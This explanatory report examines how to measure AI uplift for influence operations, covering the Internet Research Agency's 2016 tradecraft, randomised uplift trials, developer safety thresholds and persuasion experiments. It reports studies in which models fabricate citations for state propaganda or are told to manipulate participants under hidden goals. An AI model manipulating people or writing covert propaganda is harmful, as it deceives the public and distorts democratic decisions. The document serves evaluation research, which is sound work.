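# Measuring how much AI helps influence operations, and why tests of persuasive and deceptive text are difficult

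## What influence operations are and what uplift means

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or political decisions that relies at least partly on concealment. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens. Political parties, companies and hired firms run them too. The cost and speed of human writing long limited what these groups could attempt. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text on request, may have eased that limit, and developers, governments and academics are now trying to measure by how much. They call this uplift, meaning the difference between what people can achieve with an AI system and what they could achieve without it.

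Researchers disagree about how much concealment the term "influence operation" requires. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience, and leaves open whether the message is true and who sends it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, also requires the activity to be covert, in part or in whole. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) uses a much broader definition that covers any organised attempt to affect an audience, even a fast-food billboard, and then asks which attempts a democracy should accept. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to one state acting on another, but includes the openly run media of that state. The choice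 of definition affects what a test can show. A model that drafts posts for a foreign ministry's own named account assists an influence operation under the *InfoOps Bench* definition, but not under one that requires concealment.

Concealment also separates an influence operation from open campaigning. Both can involve coordination. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the researcher Shannon McGregor calls enlisting supporters in joint social media efforts a routine campaign practice. Both can also use the same argument. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users were generating comments about data centres raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI described the debate they had joined as legitimate. A hidden team that posts this argument through invented residents is running an influence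 operation, though a real resident campaigning under her own name might use the same words.

Misinformation shared in good faith is also different, because the person who shares it believes it. Operators depend on such people to spread their content, but these people are not operators. Facebook's security staff have seen real users repost operators' memes and operators reuse real users' posts, so the company does not treat content as a reliable sign of an operation. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which governs Facebook, is based on the use of false identities and applies regardless of content or ideology.

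Fraud uses many of the same methods as influence operations, but its aim is usually to take the victim's money. This difference matters for measurement because someone can count a fraud victim's losses, while a person whose opinion has shifted may not know it.

### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 U.S. presidential election. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes how the company was organised, though its contents are allegations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* adds figures from the platforms and statements by former employees.

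The operation began with years of planning. In June 2014 two employees toured at least nine American states after telling the visa authorities that they were travelling for personal reasons, and one of them later exchanged an intelligence report with the agency's executive director. A real activist later told staff posing as Americans to focus on "purple states", which either party might win. In February 2016 the agency circulated an internal outline of which candidates its writers should attack and which they should support.

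The writers, whom the agency called specialists, worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, described a per-shift quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. The writers received instructions called "technical tasks", each with a news item and the conclusion their comments should reach.

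Writing was only part of the agency's work. Employees maintained the invented personas, and the IT department rented servers in the United States to hide where the staff were. To reach more people, the agency used auxiliary accounts to repost what the main accounts published, bought advertisements, and asked the administrators of large political groups to publicise its rallies. Employees also tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and reviewers sent corrections back to the writers. One specialist, who ran a Facebook group called "Secured Borders", was reprimanded for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton.

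More than eighty people worked on the agency's American project by July 2016. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, alongside roughly $100,000 of advertising over two years. The wider programme, which also targeted audiences in Russia and elsewhere, had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month. Most of the output was unpaid posts, so a cheaper way to write them would have had some value to the agency. But a test in which a model writes posts covers only one part of the agency's work. It leaves out the need for accounts that looked American and followers who read them.

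### From text to effect

An influence operation involves several steps between producing text and achieving a political result. An operator, the person who runs the AI system for a campaign, uses the model to produce text, and somebody distributes it. Some people see it, some of them believe it, and a few act on it, for instance by voting differently or attending a rally. Goldstein and colleagues describe a similar sequence that starts earlier, with the building of the model and the propagandist's access to it.

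Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts and each reaches 200 different readers, for 200,000 in all. If 1% of those readers change their minds, that is 2,000 people, and if 2% of those act on it, that leaves 40. Using a model to double the number of posts would raise the number who act to 80 only if the extra posts reached new readers and persuaded them at the same rate. If the same 200,000 people see twice as many posts, the gain may be close to zero.

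Real campaigns rarely yield figures for more than a step or two. In August 2016 the Internet Research Agency bought Facebook advertisements for a set of rallies in Florida. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the advertisements reached over 59,000 users in the state, and over 8,300 of them, about one in seven, clicked. Nobody can work out from these counts how many people went to a rally because of the advertisements, or how many of those who clicked already supported Donald Trump.

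Clicks and shares are proxies, meaning quantities measured in place of the one that matters. Goldstein and colleagues regard them as inadequate proxies for social influence, though researchers and operators use them constantly. Former employees described the agency's managers as obsessed with page views and traffic. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, gives the example of Andrés Sepúlveda, an imprisoned Colombian operative who judged his election work partly by how fast other people picked up the rumours he had planted. A proxy can rise without any change in what it stands for. For example, angry replies from people who reject a post still add to its comment count. "Evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect," Wanless writes. As proof of an effect, she asks for a baseline to measure against, a reason to connect the action with the change, and a way to track that change in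 the audience.

The last step is occasionally visible. In 2016 the agency organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues consider that impact fairly easy to trace, because the protests would not have happened without the agency.

Some influence operations don't try to change what people believe. An operator who wants to bury an embarrassing story only needs to distract readers for a while. Other operations build relationships inside small communities and don't need to reach a wide audience. A test that measures only whether readers changed their minds would count both kinds as failures, even when they succeed.

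AI is easier to evaluate in computer security than in persuasion. A tester can run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, against a target machine and see whether it gets in. A colleague can then repeat the attempt on an identical machine. Persuasive text can't be tested this way, because a post that persuades one reader may irritate another, and someone who has already read it can't be tested again as a first-time reader.

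### Persuasive text and deceptive text

Text is persuasive if it changes what readers think or do. It is deceptive if it is meant to make them believe something false, about the world or about who wrote it. Text can be one without the other. Accurate figures about hospital waiting times can turn voters against a government, and a clumsy forgery may convince nobody.

Much of the material in real campaigns can't be classified as true or false. Quelle and colleagues give the example of a Russian claim that Ukraine cannot win the war, a prediction that no fact-checker could conclusively mark right or wrong at the time. They contrast it with the Russian claim that President Zelenskyy had bought Hitler's "Eagle's Nest" retreat, which was false.

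An influence operation can also deceive people only by hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many of them from genuine academic work. One, on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, was copied from Cambridge University Press and credited to the wrong professor. Someone checking only the facts in that article might have found nothing to correct. For this reason, Yadav and colleagues treat true information with an obscured origin as unacceptable. Definitions based on content handle this case less well. For example, Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign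 Information Manipulation* (2026) counts a campaign as information manipulation only if it spreads false or consciously distorted information.

An evaluator therefore needs separate measures for the two properties. InfoOps Bench offers one for deception. For this benchmark, Quelle and colleagues took claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, asked 17 models to write posts supporting the claims, and had another model judge the responses. Among other things, the judge recorded whether a response made the claim more harmful by adding invented citations or consequences. The Ministral models, from the French developer Mistral, did so in 62 to 67 per cent of responses. These figures measure fabrication, and a test with readers would be needed to find out whether the embellished posts convince more people than plain ones, since the embellishment could just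 as well put readers off.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift always involves two conditions:

uplift = result with the AI system − result without it

If writers with a model produce twelve usable posts an hour and comparable writers with a search engine produce nine, the uplift is three posts an hour. Uplift can also be zero or negative. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that access to AI does not improve performance.

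AI developers use "uplift" in the same sense when they set safety thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one company's description of an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model and a group without. The company's thresholds, which concern weapons and cyberattacks, refer to "material uplift". The assessors objected that the company had not specified how much uplift would be material, which a study cannot determine just by measuring the difference between the groups precisely.

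Uplift is the difference between what an operation can do with AI and what it can do without it, so a model's score alone does not measure uplift. The main figure in InfoOps Bench is integrity, the share of judged responses in which the model neither restated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. It ranged from 9.3 per cent for Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores help rank models by their readiness to cooperate, but no human writer did the same task for comparison. A propagandist may need only two minutes to write a post that Ministral produces in seconds, and saving that time helps him little if he lacks followers. Quelle and colleagues conclude that frontier models could substantially aid information operations. Their results are evidence about models' willingness to help, but measuring how much they would help requires a comparison that the study did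 not set out to make.

### Randomised trials and three kinds of validity

The usual way to make that comparison is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to a group with the AI system or a control group without it, give both groups the same task and compare the average results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use the model may differ in other ways from those who don't. If the most talented writers all chose the model, researchers would mistake their talent for the model's effect. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies of language models, most often in biology. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials, and the number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

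*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of being assigned the AI from the effect of using it, so even a well-run trial yields more than one result. If twenty propaganda writers get access, but ten never open the program and the other ten each gain six posts a day, the average gain across the group is three. The gain of three is the effect of an organisation giving its writers access, while six is the effect on those who use the tool.

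How far to trust the result depends on three kinds of validity.

A study has *construct validity* if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose researchers claim that a model helps propagandists change minds, and support this by asking a panel how credible the posts look. The AI group could score much higher without changing any reader's mind. A poorly chosen control group can also weaken construct validity. If its members have no internet access, which any real propagandist has, the model's measured benefit will include some help that a search engine would have provided.

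*Internal validity* is the extent to which a study shows that access to the AI caused the measured difference. If writers produce twelve posts an hour with a model and eight without, but half the control group secretly use a chatbot, the control average rises to ten and the researchers report an uplift of two posts an hour instead of four. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects this kind of cheating to be far more common than in drug trials, where patients in the control group would have trouble getting the drug. A model update partway through the study can also weaken internal validity if some participants use the old version and others the new one.

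*External validity* is whether a finding holds for other people, places and times. Researchers cannot readily recruit working propagandists, so they use students or professionals in trials of operators. An American student who writes English posts for an afternoon is in a very different position from a Russian employee who has a nightly quota of comments in a foreign language and months to learn the tool. The model might help the employee more than the student by making his writing more idiomatic, or less if he already has a stock of old posts to rework. Researchers cannot find out which by randomly assigning students within a trial.

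## Deciding which claim the test must support

A study can have construct validity only if its designers first decide what it should show. "This model helps propagandists" could mean that the model can write propaganda, that it will do so on request, that it makes a particular kind of operator more productive, or that it changes what voters and officials do. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as though it established another, so an evaluator needs to write down the claim before choosing participants or prompts.

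### Ability, propensity, uplift and impact

A claim about *ability* concerns the best a model can do. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can write letters to a local newspaper that the editor can't tell from residents' letters. She needs samples of the model's output, a standard to score them against, and a serious attempt at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. If the letters pass, she has her answer, but she learns less if they fail because the next tester may find a better prompt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real misuse.

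*Propensity* is how often a model produces manipulative or deceptive text under stated conditions. Testers measure it by sending many requests and counting the responses of each kind. The rate depends on the conditions, since a model may refuse a blunt request and fulfil a disguised one. The InfoOps Bench scores are evidence of propensity. A low rate may still be enough for an operator. If a model refuses nine requests in ten at random, he needs ten attempts on average to get a post, which may take a minute.

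Measuring *uplift* requires comparing an operator's output with and without AI, and the result applies only to that kind of operator. With the same model, a firm of native speakers might go from twelve usable posts an hour to fifteen, a rise of a quarter, while a team working in a foreign language might triple its output from four to twelve. A study that recruits only native speakers can't measure the uplift for teams working in a foreign language.

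*Impact* is a change in the world, such as a different vote or a dropped policy. To show that AI had an impact, a researcher needs evidence that people saw the material, that it changed what they did, and that the operation would have achieved less with human writers alone. The last kind of evidence is needed because operations can have an impact without AI. The Internet Research Agency, for example, staged its rival protests in Houston without a modern language model.

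Google DeepMind has measured models' propensity to manipulate separately from their success at persuading. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards of information. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, once by committing in principle and once with money. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with some participants. For others, they gave it a hidden goal and let it choose its tactics, but told it not to deceive anyone.

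The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Akbulut and colleagues had pointed out that a strong association would have given developers a measure they could use before release, and counting tactics in a transcript is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Results also did not carry over from one topic to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health.

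Even the experiments with people support a limited claim. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy, because a participant may have changed her mind in response to a sound argument rather than a trick. No operators took part, so the experiments can't show uplift for a propaganda team. The experiments also don't establish impact, since a participant paid to discuss a topic for five exchanges gives it more attention than someone scrolling past a post.

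### How official thresholds shape the choice

Developers run many of these tests to decide whether they can release a model. In those cases, the wording of their safety policies determines which claim the test must support. Three of these policies have treated manipulation quite differently.

**OpenAI.** In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped it. A capability now has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

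- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a believable way for the capability to kill or gravely injure people in their thousands, or to cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.
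- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI explains the removal by saying that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and that many of them call for solutions at the level of whole systems or societies. It cites its support for standards that record where content came from. It also relies on investigations of misuse and on its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

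The company does not specify which criterion persuasion fails. It is most likely severity, because the harm from a manipulated election does not convert naturally into deaths or dollars. A slow shift in public opinion is also hard to describe as instantaneous. If persuasion were removed because it is hard to measure, the removal would reflect poor tests and would be weak evidence about the size of the danger.

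Critics objected at the time. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna as saying that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. He argued that societal responses are not enough and that a developer should track a risk before it becomes a problem. OpenAI could have met this objection by putting persuasion in the "research categories", which the same revision created for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but deserve further work on how to measure them. The company moved nuclear and radiological risks there but left persuasion out.

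OpenAI has since taken up manipulation again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and names influence operations and election interference as examples. It has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than evaluating them beforehand.

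This document supplements the Preparedness Framework, whose latest version appears to be version 2. OpenAI still uses the older framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied it to a forthcoming model in August. An evaluator who tests an OpenAI model's propaganda today therefore has no company threshold to compare the result with. OpenAI prefers monitoring, which has the advantage of showing what real operators attempt. But monitoring covers only the operators the company detects, and no developer can monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

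Google DeepMind took the opposite course. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through interactions with people, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

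That definition combines several claims. The claim that the model can change beliefs and behaviour is about ability, and experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues can test it directly. The claim that this causes additional harm is about impact. No ethical experiment can test it directly, because researchers may not inflict severe harm on participants, so they have to infer large, harmful changes from small, harmless ones. The definition also refers to people who interact with the model. If a hired team uses a model to draft posts and publishes them under invented names, readers never interact with the model, so even a good test of those posts would provide little evidence about whether the model has reached this level.

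Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. In version 3.1, it also introduced "tracked capability levels" to catch significant but less extreme risks earlier, but it defined these only for weapons and misaligned models, not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate security for models at the manipulation level, partly because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

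The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, finalised on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers of models with systemic risk to always assess four dangers, including harmful manipulation. An appendix to the code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That description covers influence operations, whether or not the audience talks to the model.

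Under the code's commitments, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, signatories must build scenarios for each risk, run model evaluations, estimate the risk and keep monitoring the model once it is on the market. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date of full enforcement. Anthropic now covers harmful manipulation in its own tiered compliance framework.

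Critics have attacked the code's treatment of manipulation from both sides. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) finds the language too abstract to act on and wants the code to list concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, objected to an earlier draft in its comment *EU AI Act*. It argued that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four risks and warned that including the other three would set open developers an impossible task. Both complaints concern the lack of a specified scenario, without which a developer can't choose a test. The phrase "undermining democratic processes" doesn't give a company anything definite to measure, whereas a company that takes vote suppression as its scenario could measure whether readers come away with the wrong polling date.

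At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the EU's AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Help today and help after practice

An uplift claim also needs a time frame. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained of "a conflation of what study questions are of interest". Most studies measure how well people use AI for a task now, but those deciding whether to release a model often want to know how well people would perform a few years after its release, once they had become better at using it.

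The measured gain can depend heavily on how practised the users are. Suppose writers produce nine usable posts an hour unaided and twelve on their first afternoon with a model, an increase of a third. Three months later, the same writers have learned which drafts to discard and collected instructions that work, and they produce 27 an hour, three times their unaided rate. Both results are correct, but a company that used the first as a forecast would have missed most of the eventual gain. The opposite mistake is to test a few highly practised users and present the result as what an ordinary operator gains today.

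Practice doesn't necessarily increase uplift, because the unaided writers may also improve, or platforms may learn to recognise patterns in the model's text and remove the posts. An evaluator can measure some of these changes by testing the same people repeatedly over several weeks. If output levels off in the fifth week, the evaluator can fairly safely forecast the writers' skill for the following year, but if output is still rising when the study ends, the last measurement is a poor guide to its eventual level.

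Models and tools also improve, which is a separate source of error. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the additional software that people will probably build around them. It also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Such margins matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If operators get better at using a model, a company can restrict it on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

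### An illustrative calculation

The following example is illustrative, and its ranges are invented. It treats the total uplift of an operation as the product of three ratios, each comparing work with AI to work without it:

total uplift = output per hour × persuasion per exposure × reach per post

Here an exposure is one person seeing one post, so the product compares the number of people persuaded per hour of work with and without AI. The evaluator is 95% sure that AI multiplies output by between 3 and 8, persuasion by between 0.9 and 1.4, and reach by between 0.1 and 10. The range for reach is wide because a few posts spread very far and most hardly spread.

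Each ratio follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits ratios because it treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. The median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range, so for output it is √(3 × 8), or about 4.9. The standard deviation on the log scale is ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.92, because a 95% range spans 3.92 standard deviations. For output that is ln(8/3) ÷ 3.92, or 0.25, which, squared, gives a variance of 0.063.

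| | Median | 95% range | Variance (log scale) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.9 | 3 to 8 | 0.063 | 4% |
| Persuasion per exposure | 1.12 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.013 | 1% |
| Reach per post | 1.0 | 0.1 to 10 | 1.380 | 95% |
| Total uplift | 5.5 | 0.5 to 58 | 1.455 | 100% |

If the three ratios are independent, their medians multiply and their log variances add. Their product has a median of about 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.21 on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.96 × 1.21), or about 10.7, gives the 95% range. So AI might halve the operation's effect or make it nearly sixty times as large, and the chance that AI reduces the effect is about 8%.

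If a large, careful study determined both output and persuasion exactly, the range for total uplift would narrow only to 0.55 to 55. Halving the uncertainty about reach on the log scale instead, to between 0.32 and 3.2, would narrow the range much more, to roughly 1.5 to 20, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that AI helps.

The independence assumption is probably false, since reach per post may fall as output rises. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two on the log scale, the range would be about 0.7 to 45, which is still very wide.

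The result also depends on the operator. A state broadcaster with a settled readership might know that AI will change its reach per post by a factor of only 0.8 to 1.25. Its total uplift would then lie between about 3 and 10, with output accounting for about 70% of the variance, so a good study of its writers would be worth running. For an operation that has to find its audience, the same study would not reduce the main uncertainty, which is reach. If a test found that readers of AI-written posts changed their minds 12% more often than readers of human-written ones, with a margin of two points either way, that would be a precise finding about those posts and those readers. It would not show that AI makes the operation 12% more effective, because the test does not measure output or reach.

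## Choosing what the AI is compared with

If readers of AI-written posts change their minds 12% more often than readers of human-written posts, that figure depends partly on who the human writers were. The model would easily outperform bored students but might do worse than experienced propagandists. Uplift is the difference between results with the model and results from a baseline the evaluator chooses. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin compares this with medicine, where the same drug can look useful against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. In an influence operation, the equivalent of the existing treatment is whatever the operator would do without the model.

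### What each baseline can answer

The easiest baseline to beat is no message, or a chat about something unrelated. This comparison shows whether a text has any effect, but it is a poor measure of uplift because a propagandist without a model would still publish something. According to Tappin, recent chatbots have consistently large effects when the comparison group sees no persuasion, smaller effects when it reads a fixed persuasive text, and no clear advantage over video advertisements.

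Unaided amateurs are the right comparison for an operation run by a handful of volunteers with no trained writers, but amateurs in an experiment may not try very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, warn that unmotivated people can make an AI system's lead look larger than it is, so they paid participants for results. Participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions while chatting with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

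The quiz takers chose Claude's side on 67.5% of questions and the human persuaders' side on 59.9%, so Claude led by 7.6 points. Its lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. Someone who ignored the persuader would still have agreed about half the time, because the persuader's side was random. Compared with no persuasion, Claude gained about 17.5 points and the humans about 10. A report that gave only the 17.5-point gain would make Claude look more than twice as persuasive as one that gave only its 7.6-point lead over people.

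Governments and hired firms already employ writers, so for them the useful comparison is between the model and paid professionals. The result shows whether the model could replace some of the staff or let them do more. However, professionals cost far more to recruit for a study than amateurs.

Any real operator can also search the web. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift is the third result minus the first, and comparing the third with the second shows whether the people contributed anything. If writers produce nine usable posts an hour with a search engine, and the model produces 14 with or without them, the uplift is five posts an hour, but the writers are only passing on the model's work. An apparent benefit can also disappear when AI is compared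 with search. Tappin describes experiments in which people who researched crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who did no research, but no better than people who searched the web.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has the narrower question of what it would add to the tools operators already have. The baseline is then an older model or one that anyone can download. If a downloadable model already raises a team's output from nine posts an hour to 20, and the new model raises it to 22, the release adds two posts an hour, and most of the harm from faster writing would happen without it.

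### Why the baseline moves

As AI tools become common, fewer people work without them. A propaganda firm that has used chatbots for three years is no longer an unaided team, and it would not become one again if a developer withheld its next model.

Some developers deal with this by fixing the baseline at a past date. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's policy, which measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of biological and chemical risk, cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" for a control group. Such conditions are becoming hard to recreate because search engines now include AI features and the web contains AI-written pages. Even a participant who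 never opens a chatbot may get some help from AI.

A fixed baseline and a current one can give very different results for the same model. Suppose writers with 2021 tools produce nine posts an hour, and each of five successive models raises output by 20% over the one before. Writers with the fifth model produce about 22 posts an hour, roughly two and a half times the original rate. An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor would report only a 20% increase each time and might never raise an alarm. Comparing the fifth model with 2021 tools would show the total increase, but the evaluator could wrongly attribute all of it to the latest release. Someone deciding whether society needs better defences should look at the total increase. A decision about one release depends mainly on the increase over the previous model, provided that someone is also tracking the total.

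### AI against five kinds of human persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the human baseline matters. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the period, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

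The researchers made an unusual effort to find strong human opponents. They began with 132 randomly chosen online workers, who were paid £12 an hour and could win a £10 bonus. They also ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour.

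Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
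| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against AI held to human length and speed | 43 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The coaching probably helped less than it appears to in the table, because the debaters' own improvement was only about one point and could have been due to chance. No individual persuader did convincingly better than the AI.

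The last row comes from a condition in which the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per reply, with a 92-second delay. This was close to the debaters' pace before coaching, when they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. Without the limits, the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver.

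The same experiments therefore support a lead of eight points, four points or nothing, depending on the comparison. A campaign run by volunteers would gain far more from replacing its persuaders with AI than one that employs champion debaters. None of these figures measures uplift as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses the term, because the AI replaced the human persuaders rather than assisting them. A debater who could edit the AI's drafts might have done better than either alone, or might have slowed the AI down.

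Researchers often match the length of AI and human messages to make a comparison fair. This makes sense if they want to know whether a model writes better sentences. But an operator who uses a model also gets its speed and volume, and a test that equalises these removes part of what the AI contributes. It removes less on a platform that limits posts to a few hundred characters, where the matched comparison is closer to real conditions, although the AI could still answer thousands of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

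The study's rules may also have held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real propaganda team can paste in prepared answers, which would give it some of the AI's speed without using AI.

The leads also shrank over time. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

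The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers knew the cause well, because their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but they had not learned to present it in typed conversations.

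Donations are better evidence than ratings on a scale, because participants gave up real money. But the difference between the AI and the canvassers was less than 15 pence, out of a £1 bonus that participants had only just received. The firm's earlier campaigns for the same charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus may be much harder to persuade when the request is for £36.50, or for a vote. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

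### Why an earlier review found no difference

A year earlier, the published evidence had suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 direct comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers on a 100-point scale typically spread by 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 is half a point.

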